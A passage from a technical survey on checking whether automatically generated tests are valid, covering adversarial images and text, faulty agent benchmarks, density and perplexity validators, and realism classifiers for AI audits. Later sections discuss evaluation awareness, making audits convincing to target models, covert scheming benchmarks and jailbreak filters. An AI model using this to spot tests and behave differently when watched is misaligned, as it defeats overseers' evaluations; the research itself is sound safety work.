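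Verdicts on DLFuzz's images differ so much because it adds slight noise to the whole picture. Every real image in the collection has a pure black background, so a model trained on them flags a speckled background as unfamiliar, while a person ignores the speckles and reads the digit. Validators can also be too lenient. DAIV and SelfOracle accepted all of Sinvad's pizza pictures, but people rejected four of the ten on which the human judges agreed. Those four had familiar textures that did not form an object.

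The choice of validator can reverse a comparison. DeepXplore's tiny black rectangles did much better than its larger patch under Dola and colleagues' density model. But when Zhang, Keung and colleagues asked people about the same two alterations, people accepted 96% of the digits with a patch and only 80% of those with the rectangles.

Studies that ask people to judge validity still disagree somewhat. Riccio and Tonella's assessors accepted every Sinvad digit on which they agreed, but the volunteers in the 2024 study accepted only 52% of Sinvad's digits. The two teams used different classifiers and starting images, and the later team's digits may have been blurrier. So a rate measured on one configuration of a generator may not hold for another.

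The invalid share also depends on how a study treats images its assessors disagree about. Of the 500 house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study, both assessors accepted 296, both rejected 70, and they split on the other 134. Riccio and Tonella dropped the disputed images, which gives an invalid share of 19%. Counting them as valid would lower it to 14%, and counting them as invalid would raise it to 41%. Maryam and colleagues kept disputed images in the total but did not count them as valid, so their figure of 35% valid for house numbers should be compared with 59% (296 of 500) in the earlier study, not the published 81%.

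### Text

Attacks on text classifiers often replace individual words until the classifier changes its answer, and they have the same two problems. For example, an attack might change "funny" to "laughable" in a review of a comedy. The sentence is still good English, but the praise has become an insult, so a classifier that switches from "positive" to "negative" is right.

Studies of text use the word *validity* differently. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if its original label still holds, which is label preservation as used above. It assesses naturalness separately, by whether readers find the text suspicious, whether it is grammatical, and whether it is clear and keeps its original meaning. Because people also make grammatical mistakes, the study counts the errors that an attack introduces separately from the total.

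To estimate how much automated search degrades text, we also need to compare its output with changes made by people. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier by changing individual words, and succeeded in about half of the cases. Other crowdworkers then judged the human and machine versions. The human versions had fewer new grammatical errors than those from most of the automated attacks, but overall the two kinds of text were similar in naturalness and grammaticality. Some of the awkwardness of adversarial text therefore probably comes from the restriction to changing single words rather than from the automated search.

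### Agent benchmarks

Experts write many agent benchmarks by hand, so the faults in these benchmarks give a rough idea of how often an agent's task is broken even when nobody has searched for failures.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for three kinds of fault. The instructions may leave out something the grader requires. The environment may lack something the task needs, as when the agent must read a project's version history but the machine has neither the history nor the program for reading it. Or the grader may reject correct solutions, accept wrong ones, or rely on a wrong answer key.

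The model flagged 25.7% of tasks as having a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was 14.1% for coding tasks, 20.6% for other agent and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% for safety and alignment tasks. About half of the issues in safety benchmarks concerned grading, and many of these benchmarks rely on a language model judge or a written rubric.

A model produced these verdicts, and they contain errors in both directions, so the true rate of faulty tasks could be higher or lower than reported. Reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. The sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the findings on safety tasks could be more or less reliable. The auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently proposed fixes for.

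In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from recorded failures, which is closer to what a developer reading an audit report does. They reviewed the actions and screenshots from 150 failures, drawn from five benchmarks, by agents that operate websites and desktop software. In 16 cases the agent had succeeded and the grader was wrong. In another seven the task was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery, and in another a CAPTCHA blocked a search for a restaurant. These 23 cases mean that 15.3% of the recorded failures were invalid, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%. Another five cases were unclear.

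WebArena's grader rejected correct answers in 5 of 23 cases, and 5 of 23 tasks in AssistantBench, which uses the live web, were broken. WorkArena, where a program checks the records that the agent was supposed to change, had no wrong verdicts in 24 cases, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. People reviewed 104 of the 150 cases, including every one on which two language models disagreed. For the other 46, the verdict is the one both models gave. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their figures do not cover cases where a grader wrongly recorded a success.

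Audits by a benchmark's own developers can give more favourable results. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), two human auditors reviewed 180 tasks and considered the rubrics sound in the vast majority. Such results also depend on what the auditors count as a flaw. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which traces one agent's failures to either the agent or the benchmark, notes that reasonable annotators could disagree about whether a specification is unclear or just allows several ways of presenting the answer.

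### Scenarios generated for agents

Evidence on automatically generated agent scenarios is limited. The measurement a developer would most want is one where people judge whether each scenario in a random sample of a search's unfiltered scenarios had a right response. No figure in this part comes from such a measurement.

The closest early result comes from ToolEmu, a 2024 system in which GPT-4 simulates the agent's tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that people confirmed 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as real-world risks. The remaining 31.2% is the share of reported failures that were wrong. The survey calls this a false positive rate, a term that usually means the share of harmless runs that a system flags.

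In Mishra and colleagues' flight-booking study, about three-quarters of the reported failures that were checked had been flagged wrongly, a much worse result than ToolEmu's. Both figures concern reported failures, so neither gives the share of all generated scenarios that were invalid.

Several teams have asked people to rate the scenarios, but usually after removing the worst ones. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators reviewed 160 of 960 automatically expanded scenarios and noted a specific problem in 13, or 8%. The most common problems were unclear roles or tasks and scenarios that did not match the risk they were meant to test. These scenarios had already passed a filter, and the annotators did not have to note problems, so problems were probably more common in the generator's raw output.

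*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) includes scenarios from Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, as well as some from a second generator and some written by hand. Five people rated each scenario, and the average realism score was 4.10 out of 5. But reviewers had already checked the machine-generated scenarios for realism, so the score is weak evidence of how realistic Petri's scenarios are without such a review.

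A plausible scenario can also be impossible to complete. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests whether agents scheme by covertly pursuing goals of their own. Human raters gave 40 of its generated scenarios average scores of 3.88 for the plausibility of the agent's role and 3.83 for that of its environment, but only 2.93 for whether the tools suited the task and 2.70 for whether the task could be solved. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), reviewers rejected generated scenarios for similar reasons, including ambiguous prompts, wrong expected actions and unrealistic tool simulations.

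Some published counts of excluded tests are not invalidity rates, because tests are also excluded for other reasons. For *AgentRedBench* (2026), which covers attacks on agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack, a model wrote 1,731 scenarios. Only 648 of them produced at least a partial success against a Claude Haiku model, and the final tests used 215. *AgentRedBench* attributes the exclusion of the other 1,516 to faults such as invented tool names, but 433 of those had worked against Haiku and were excluded only because of a cap on similar scenarios or a time limit. Some of the remaining 1,083 may have been valid attacks that Haiku resisted.

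Other generators rely mainly on instructions to the model that writes the tests. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, generated 500 test cases for each of 12 environments, such as email and travel booking. They gave the generator descriptions of the tools, several examples, and a requirement that the data make the task possible. A program then discarded cases in the wrong format, such as those with a missing bracket, but it could not detect tasks that contradicted themselves.

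Their scenarios also include users who have explicitly given up the right to confirm a choice. If such a user asks an agent to forward a document to "the billing head", and the agent picks one of two people with that title, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it failed. The study's main measure is the share of all generated cases in which the agent still behaved unsafely after receiving safety rules drawn from existing benchmarks. It reached 78% in one environment, and that figure includes any invalid cases. Having people review even 100 randomly chosen cases would help show how many are invalid. If they found 20, the true rate would probably lie between 13% and 29%.

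## Density models as validity checks

A developer with thousands of generated tests can't have two people check each one, so researchers have tried to automate the check. Most automated validators fit a model to normal data, usually the data that trained the target, then score each new input with it and reject inputs whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. This method needs few or no examples of invalid input, which is useful because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that isn't a digit. But the score measures only how closely an input resembles the normal data, so a validator can reject an unusual input that has a right answer or accept a typical-looking one that doesn't.

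### Three kinds of score

PixelCNN++ estimates probability directly. It goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The log-probability of the image is the sum over all pixels:

**log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)**

None of DLFuzz's noisy digits passed, because each grey speckle on their black backgrounds is hard to predict and lowers the sum.

DAIV and SelfOracle use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Both learn only from normal images, so they tend to rebuild normal images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle's score is the difference between the image x and the rebuilt version x̂:

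**error(x) = ‖x − x̂‖**

DAIV's encoder produces a range of possible lists instead of a single one, and its decoder returns a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel. DAIV draws L lists from the range and averages the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image:

**reconstruction probability(x) = (1/L) Σₗ p(x | μₗ, σₗ)**

The usual rivals to these models measure distance. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and the validator checks how far the new image lies from normal ones. DeepKNN takes the distance from the new image's features, z, to those of its k-th nearest training image. DeepSVDD trains an encoder φ that packs normal images into a sphere, then measures the distance from the sphere's center c:

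**DeepKNN: d(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖**

**DeepSVDD: d(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖**

Features usually respond more to shapes than to single pixels, so faint noise should move an image less in feature space. Consistent with this, both distance measures accepted at least 85% of DLFuzz's digits.

### Setting the threshold

Someone must choose a cut-off to turn a validator's score into a decision that an input is valid or invalid. For PixelCNN++ and DeepKNN, Zhang, Keung and colleagues set the cut-off so that 95% of real test images pass, which means these validators reject one real image in twenty by design. For DeepSVDD, they used the radius of the trained sphere.

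SelfOracle's users choose a false-alarm rate, fit a Gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of the training images, and set the threshold so that the chosen fraction of the distribution lies above it. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%, which means rejecting about one normal image in 10,000. This rate doesn't measure how many invalid images will pass.

DAIV needs a second dataset of anomalous images. Dola and colleagues used small pictures of clothing as the anomalies for handwritten digits, and photographs of animals and vehicles as the anomalies for house numbers. They scored both datasets, tried many thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found):

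**F = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)**

The best thresholds scored 0.99 out of 1 for digits and 0.94 for house numbers. But these scores show only that DAIV can distinguish digits from unrelated images, such as shirts. A search that alters real digits produces cases that are much harder to judge.

The choice of threshold can change whether half of a test set counts as valid. SelfOracle accepted 99% of DeepXplore's altered house-number images, while DAIV, whose autoencoder has almost the same structure, accepted 51%. According to Riccio and Tonella, the images had characteristics found in 99.99% of the training data, but DAIV placed half of them closer to images of animals and vehicles. SelfOracle's verdicts matched human judgments on 75% of these images, and DAIV's matched on 46%.

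Sometimes no threshold separates valid images from anomalies. For ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella used photographs of celebrities as the anomalies. The autoencoder also reconstructed many of the faces well, so their scores overlapped heavily with those of the ImageNet images. Riccio and Tonella recommend DAIV only when the anomalous images differ in low-level features, such as textures and edges, as well as in subject.

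### Agreement with people

DAIV and SelfOracle agreed with human assessors on 78% of images, averaged over Riccio and Tonella's three datasets. Because most of the images were valid, a validator that accepted everything would have scored 88% by the same calculation.

The validators did especially poorly on handwritten digits. The human assessors agreed on 478 digits and judged 19 of them invalid, but both validators accepted all 19. DAIV rejected 138 digits and SelfOracle rejected 60, all of which the assessors had judged valid.

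Zhang, Keung and colleagues report agreement of 49% to 77% for four validators. The table sums their counts across five kinds of alteration, with 100 images of each kind per dataset.

| Validator | Invalid digits caught (of 81) | Valid digits rejected (of 419) | Invalid driving images caught (of 125) | Valid driving images rejected (of 375) | Agreement with people (digits / driving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
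| PixelCNN++ | 51 | 225 | 75 | 141 | 49% / 62% |
| DAIV | 10 | 176 | 0 | 74 | 51% / 60% |
| DeepKNN | 38 | 95 | 17 | 30 | 72% / 72% |
| DeepSVDD | 9 | 85 | 14 | 6 | 69% / 77% |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84% / 75% |

Zhang, Keung and colleagues recommend the distance measures, particularly for complex images, because their results match human judgments most often. The counts make this advice less convincing. DeepSVDD matches human judgments best on driving images mainly because it rejects very few images, and it missed 111 of the 125 invalid ones. PixelCNN++ caught the most invalid images among both digits and driving images, but it also rejected more than half of the valid digits.

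A developer who uses a validator as a filter mostly cares what share of the remaining inputs are valid. People judged 84% of all the digits valid, compared with 88% of those DeepKNN accepted and 77% of those DAIV accepted, so filtering with DAIV would have made the test set worse. These figures depend on the mix of generators, since DAIV did badly largely because it rejected the patched and speckled digits that people could read.

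### Unfamiliar style and familiar texture

The mistakes run in both directions, and two of Riccio and Tonella's cases show why. DeepJanus's vector drawings of house numbers come out as black-and-white outlines, whereas the training data are color photographs of walls and doors. DAIV accepted none of these images and SelfOracle accepted 1%. People recognised a house number in 61% of those on which they agreed. (Few of these images would have been useful tests, however, because only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit.)

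Both validators made the opposite mistake on Sinvad's "pizza" pictures, accepting the four patchworks of familiar texture that people rejected. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns to rebuild almost any texture, so it can rebuild a meaningless arrangement of textures about as well as a real pizza.

More training data won't necessarily fix this, since the variety in its training data made the ImageNet autoencoder so permissive. Riccio and Tonella suggest adding faint noise to training images so that validators accept harmless speckles. They also suggest giving validators information about what the images mean, possibly collected from people.

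### Why foreign images can score higher than familiar ones

Direct likelihood can also rank unfamiliar kinds of data above familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small animal and vehicle photographs. Glow is a normalizing flow, which converts images into random noise by reversible steps and can therefore calculate an exact density for any image. It gave higher densities to images of house numbers, which were not part of its training data, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs.

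The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 color values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, the predecessor of PixelCNN++, and for several other pairs of datasets. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10.

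Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain the asymmetry with a formula from earlier work. Call the normal data P and the foreign data Q. The average log-density that a model gives to P equals −H(P) − KL(P‖model), where the entropy H measures how varied the data are and the divergence KL measures how badly the model fits them. Subtracting the same expression for Q gives:

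**average log-density of P − average log-density of Q = [H(Q) − H(P)] + [KL(Q‖model) − KL(P‖model)]**

The check works on average if the result is positive. But if the foreign images are much less varied than the normal ones, the first bracket is a large negative number and can outweigh the second, even if the model fits P well. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so their pixels are easier to predict. When Kim and Yoon made the house numbers harder to predict by adding faint noise, detection went from almost always wrong to almost perfect.

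This matters for test generation because a search can easily produce simple images. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. Dola and colleagues knew about the paradox and chose handwritten digits and house numbers partly because models trained on them had not shown it. A team that tests a classifier of ordinary photographs can't assume the same of its density model.

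One reply is to reject inputs whose probability is too high as well as those whose probability is too low. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that practically every real run is one of them. A threshold on probability would accept 100 heads. A typicality test rejects it, because it accepts only inputs whose log-probability is close to the average for normal data:

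**accept x if | −log p(x) − H | ≤ ε**

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over normal data, and ε is the tolerance. According to Kim and Yoon, this test can do better than plain likelihood. But a foreign image can have an ordinary log-probability by coincidence. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also reports a dispute over whether typicality is the right explanation. Some researchers instead blame errors in the model's density estimates. Both could contribute. Training barely checks a model's density in regions with no data, so a model can fit normal images well but be badly wrong about images of house numbers.

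Another reply is to compare two models. A background model learns general properties of images, such as smooth areas, and the score is the difference:

**score(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)**

If an image is probable only because it is smooth, both terms are high and cancel out. The background model is hard to choose. It is often a second model trained on altered copies of the normal data. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) compared several alterations by how often the score ranked a random house number as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 image. The rate was 95% with blurred copies and 5% with random alterations, which is far worse than guessing. The rate with blurred copies fell to 31% when the house numbers were 1.8 times as bright. A developer who doesn't know in advance what the invalid tests will look like has no obvious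 way to choose an alteration.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists further corrections, such as adjusting for an image's complexity, and criticizes them all for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. The paradox seems to be less common in tabular data, judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

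Kim and Yoon's own method compares the features of each new image with those of stored normal images, adds more noise to the image the less similar it is, and then calculates the density. This ranked normal images above foreign ones for ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when they replaced the image entirely with noise whose strength depended only on the similarity. So almost all the information about content came from the similarity score, a distance in feature space much like DeepKNN's, rather than from the density model. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) also uses features, regenerating the image with a diffusion model and comparing the two versions inside the classifier under test.

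### Adding density to the search

Instead of filtering tests afterwards, a search can look for failures and high density at the same time. Dola and colleagues added DAIV's reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's score:

**J(x) = failure score(x) + λ · density(x)**

If the weight λ is too small, the search ignores density, and if it is too large, the search stays near ordinary images and finds few failures. Dola and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best. DeepXplore then adjusts the pixels step by step as before, but now to increase J. It saves an image as a test once the classifiers disagree and the density is above the threshold. It spends at most 30 steps on each starting image.

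As measured by DAIV, this produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits as DeepXplore alone and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. For one digit classifier, the number of valid tests from 200 starting images rose from 1 to 29. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7, because the search spent less time on images that DAIV would reject.

Zhang, Keung and colleagues tried eight combinations of alteration and validator and asked people to judge whether the resulting images were valid. The share judged valid rose by 2 to 10 percentage points in four combinations. It didn't change in the other four, where people already accepted 99% or 100% of the images. The largest gain, from 75% to 85% of driving images with altered lighting, could be due to chance because each group had only 100 images.

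Part of the gap between 5.6 times and a few percentage points is arithmetic, since a generator whose images people already accept 96% of the time has little room to improve. The improvement measured by DAIV was so large because DAIV had rejected nearly all of the original images, including many that people would probably have accepted. The search learned to produce images that DAIV accepts, which is only partly the same as producing better tests.

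Zhang, Keung and colleagues added DeepKNN's distance to DeepXplore's search and kept only images that DeepKNN accepted. On digits covered with a patch, DeepKNN's acceptance rate therefore rose from 81% to 100%, while DAIV's rose only from 2% to 3%, DeepSVDD's fell from 32% to 30%, and people's rose from 96% to 98%. Once a search uses a validator, that validator's acceptance rate is no longer independent evidence that the tests are valid. To find out whether the tests improved, a developer needs people, or at least a validator that the search has never used, to check them.

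A search can also work entirely inside a generative model. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, attach the decoder of an autoencoder to the front of the target and search over the decoder's input numbers, z, instead of over pixels:

**find z such that target(decoder(z)) breaks the rule**

The decoder can then generate every candidate, so no weight λ is needed. In the experiments, the resulting failures resembled the training data much more closely, both visually and by standard similarity measures.

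Sinvad searches in the same way. In *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, its developers, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), asked more than 500 people whether images from Sinvad and other methods looked like each of two classes. People found Sinvad's images more ambiguous, which Kang and colleagues take as evidence of realism because random noise doesn't look like two digits at once. But an image that people can read as either a 4 or a 9 has no clear right answer, so it is a poor test of whether a classifier is wrong. As already noted, Zhang, Keung and colleagues' volunteers rejected about half of Sinvad's digits. Restricting a search to images a decoder can produce helps only to the extent that those images are valid.

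### Perplexity

For text, the usual density score is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

**perplexity = (1/p₁ · 1/p₂ · … · 1/pₙ)^(1/n)**

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The inverses multiply to 64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. If the last token is instead gibberish with a probability of 0.0001, the product is 160,000 and the perplexity is 20.

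Perplexity can miss a single bad token in a long text because it averages over all the tokens. If the same piece of gibberish follows 39 ordinary tokens, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 3.5. Total probability has the opposite problem. Every additional token lowers it, so long texts look improbable even when they are ordinary.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, deal with this by scoring short windows. They wanted to compare attacks on chat models fairly, counting only those whose text could plausibly occur in real writing. Their model simply counts pairs of adjacent tokens in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text:

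**p(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token**

The check rejects a text if any window of eight tokens has a perplexity above 38,276, a threshold chosen so that 99.9% of real text would pass. The model can't assess whether a whole sentence is coherent, but it takes little compute, it gives the same score whichever chat model is under test, and a developer can see which pair of tokens caused a rejection. However, longer texts are more likely to be rejected because they contain more windows. If each window of ordinary text had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a text with 1,000 windows would fail about 63% of the time.

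Perplexity also depends on language and style. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 English requests into 12 languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions and 69% of the Finnish ones, but none of the Korean or Chinese ones. The requests meant the same thing in every language, so they were equally valid. The researchers think the causes include complex word forms and training data and a tokenizer designed mainly for English.

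Coding agents constantly read text that looks improbable by this measure. A log file may contain timestamps, memory addresses and the 40-character codes that identify versions of a project. Each character in these codes is effectively chosen at random from 16 options. If each token holds two characters, even a perfect model can assign the right token a probability of only 1/256, so the code has a perplexity of about 256. A filter strict enough to catch slightly awkward prose would therefore reject many real log files.

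An impossible request can still have low perplexity. "Make the failing test pass, but don't change the code or the tests" would score low because its phrases are common and its grammar is correct. The contradiction lies in how the request relates to the project, which the model's token probabilities may barely reflect. Perplexity can catch the gibberish that some prompt searches append to a request, but it is a poor check on scenarios from a language-model auditor, which writes fluently whether or not its scenario makes sense.

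### Agent transcripts

Scoring a whole agent transcript includes scoring the agent's own behavior. Serious failures are rare in normal sessions, so a model fitted to those sessions will tend to give a real failure a low density. A developer who discarded every improbable transcript would therefore discard many of the failures the search was meant to find.

It makes more sense to score only what the auditor supplied. *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes a security monitor for agents, traces anomalies to two sources, the user's instructions and the responses of tools. In a simulated audit, the auditor may write both. A developer could therefore calculate:

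**score = average of log p(token | everything before it), over user messages and tool results only**

The agent's actions still matter as context. An error message is improbable at the start of a session but likely after the agent has called a tool incorrectly, so a proper response to a strange action doesn't lower the simulation's score. A file whose contents change between two readings should get a low score, provided the model can condition on the earlier version.

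Most published detectors for agents are designed to catch the agent's mistakes while it works rather than to check validity, but their results still show how well density methods handle sequences of actions. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) fitted three standard anomaly detectors to thousands of normal plans, representing each plan by the average of its steps' features. GPT-5 made the anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good plans, such as closing a music app halfway through a request for new music.

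The best detector, a variational autoencoder, had an F-measure of 0.69. The other two scored 0.55 and 0.53, worse than the roughly 0.63 that flagging every plan would have scored. Advani blames the averaging, since one wrong step hardly changes the average of a long plan. The same dilution affects perplexity.

Advani's own model reads the steps in order and learns both to rebuild the sequence and to judge whether the plan fits the task. It scored 0.92. In a separate comparison on validation data, a version that only rebuilt sequences scored 0.75, and one that only matched plans to tasks scored 0.82, so knowing what the user asked for helped more than knowing what plans normally look like. The F-measure fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten. The model compresses every plan into 128 numbers, so it rebuilds long plans less accurately even when nothing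 is wrong with them. This could be a problem for long audits such as Kissane and colleagues', which ran for up to 60 turns.

An anomaly can consist entirely of plausible steps, so a detector has to consider the whole sequence. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that includes agents going round in circles, continuing after the task is finished, and inventing a plan for a task that has become impossible. They trained a language model on tens of thousands of labelled examples to detect such anomalies. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews similar detectors and finds that several depend on labelled data and one needs access to the agent's internal workings. These detectors depart from the simpler method of fitting a model to normal data and rejecting whatever is improbable.

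Even the simple recipe needs a collection of normal data, which an outside tester may not have. *DANDI* (Kim and Yoo, 2025) replaced the missing training data for image classifiers with images generated by Stable Diffusion. The resulting scores ranked test images much as scores based on the real training data did, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88 on two datasets. A tester could similarly ask a language model to write ordinary agent sessions and use those as the standard. But if the same model also plays the auditor, its invented file names and overly tidy tool results would appear in both the audits and the standard, and the validator would accept them as normal.

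## Trained classifiers and language models as validators

A density model learns only from normal data, so it can't tell which departures from that data matter to people. Developers have tried to supply this knowledge by training a classifier on examples that people have marked valid or invalid, or by asking a language model whether a transcript looks real. Training on human labels has worked fairly well for images, but researchers working with agent transcripts have mostly asked language models.

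### Learning from human labels

SmartInside AI sells software that spots faults in photographs of power equipment. Its photographs came from South Korea, so the company used an image model to add rain, fog and snow to test how well the software would work in Canadian weather. Some of the resulting images were useless as tests, including one with snow so thick that even an expert couldn't have seen a fault.

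Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, describe a validator for such pictures, HiL-TV. It compares each altered picture with its original using 13 measures. Some work on pixels, such as the mean squared difference, and others on features that a neural network extracts. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder is also among the 13. A simple classifier then learns which combinations of these numbers go with pictures that people call valid:

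1. People label part of the collection, such as 10%, and the classifier trains on it.
2. The classifier predicts labels for the rest. The program accepts every prediction whose confidence exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%.
3. People label a small random batch of the pictures that remain.
4. The classifier retrains on everything labelled so far, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until no pictures remain.

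This is called active learning, because people label only the cases that are hard for the program. One risk is that "everything labelled so far" includes the classifier's own accepted predictions, so an early confident mistake becomes training data.

Two trained labellers first rejected pictures that were distorted or made no sense. The company's experts then checked whether each remaining picture had kept the defects of the original, such as a cracked insulator. The labels therefore cover both validity and label preservation, which a density model can't check. In the final set of 6,493 pictures, 54% were valid.

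Ghobari and colleagues also used a public collection of 1,574 small photographs. An altered photograph counted as valid if people still gave it its original label ("car" or "not car"). The table shows how much labelling HiL-TV needed. The reported accuracy counts labels from people as correct, so the last column gives the implied error rate for the classifier's labels.

| Collection | Accuracy | Share labelled by people | Implied errors among the classifier's labels |
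|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 96% | 19.5% | 5% |
| Power equipment | 99% | 43% | 2% |
| Public photographs | 96% | 48.8% | 8% |
| Public photographs | 99% | 82.1% | 6% |

Labor savings were large for the power equipment but small for the public photographs, where people had to label four out of five pictures to reach 99%.

HiL-TV still did much better than two older methods that set a threshold on a single measure. With the same number of human labels, using all 13 measures gave an average accuracy about 5 points higher than using visual information fidelity alone and 15 points higher than using reconstruction error alone. Active learning added another 7.5 points, bringing the average to 97%. Some of that gain presumably comes from handing the hardest pictures to people. Reconstruction error had almost no relation to the human verdicts on power equipment (a correlation of 0.02, against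 0.78 for the best feature measure). Ghobari and colleagues think this is mainly because they didn't redesign the autoencoder for these photographs.

These accuracies apply to fairly clear cases, because the researchers dropped the roughly 13% of power-equipment pictures on which the two labellers disagreed. The method also needs an original to compare with. An auditor that invents a scenario has no original, so the closest use for agents would be tests that alter a recorded session. Labelling would also take longer for agents. Reaching 96% on the power equipment took about 1,270 labels, and if someone needed ten minutes to read each agent transcript, the same number would take over 200 hours.

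### A classifier that reviews the auditor

The realism classifier in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is a language model with written instructions, so it needs no human labels. It checks each turn before the auditor sends it. If the turn looks implausible, the classifier triggers a rewrite, and the target never sees the original.

The classifier is meant to reduce *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Some signs of a test are *task-driven*, which means they come from the scenario itself, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals. Others are *environment-driven* and come from careless simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tools that contradict each other. The classifier is supposed to remove only the environment-driven signs, because a scenario often needs the task-driven ones to test anything.

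It can be hard to tell a simulation error from an intended part of the task. In the example of the coding agent with the impossible test, a file whose contents change between two readings is clearly a simulation error. The impossible test is part of the task, but a classifier could easily mistake it for an obvious trap and ask the auditor to remove it. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes blocks too much or too little.

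Anthropic tested the classifier and the rewritten seed instructions described earlier on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. The rewrite also moved opportunities for misbehavior to later, less obvious places. On Claude models, the median relative fall in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the rewritten seeds alone, and 47.3% with both. After a relative fall of 47.3%, a model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of audits would still do so in about 10.5%. Anthropic developed both methods to reduce spoken suspicion, and had no concrete evidence of how much unspoken suspicion fell.

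The changes also led several targets to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, especially when Anthropic used both measures. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the planted opportunity, which now came late and among mundane material. A developer who sees fewer failures after making an audit more realistic should therefore check whether the target ever opened the file or message that contained the opportunity before concluding that it behaves better.

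Checking an audit turn by turn can also miss problems that only show in the whole conversation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* tested a generator of user messages that made single messages more realistic but not whole audits. With the generator, a judge mistook the auditor's opening message for the real one in 47% of comparisons, up from 23% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the judge often objected that the story as a whole was too neat, which no single message would reveal.

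### The realism win rate

Kissane and colleagues use the realism win rate to measure how convincing a whole transcript is. The procedure is:

1. Take one audit transcript and a set of N transcripts from real use.
2. Pair the audit transcript with each of the real ones.
3. Tell a judge model that one transcript in the pair comes from a test and the other from a real user, and ask it to rank them by realism.
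4. Count the pairs in which the judge ranks the audit transcript as more realistic.

**realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge takes the audit for the real transcript) / N**

If the audit fools the judge in 8 of 25 pairs, the win rate is 32%.

Pairing is meant to correct for judges that give low ratings to every transcript. When a judge rates a single transcript low, the cause may be this bias or an unconvincing transcript. In a pair, the bias affects both transcripts and should cancel out. But pairing works only if the real transcripts resemble the audit in subject and stakes. If the audit involves an agent about to be shut down and the real sessions are all routine bug fixes, the judge can pick the more dramatic transcript without detecting any flaw in the simulation.

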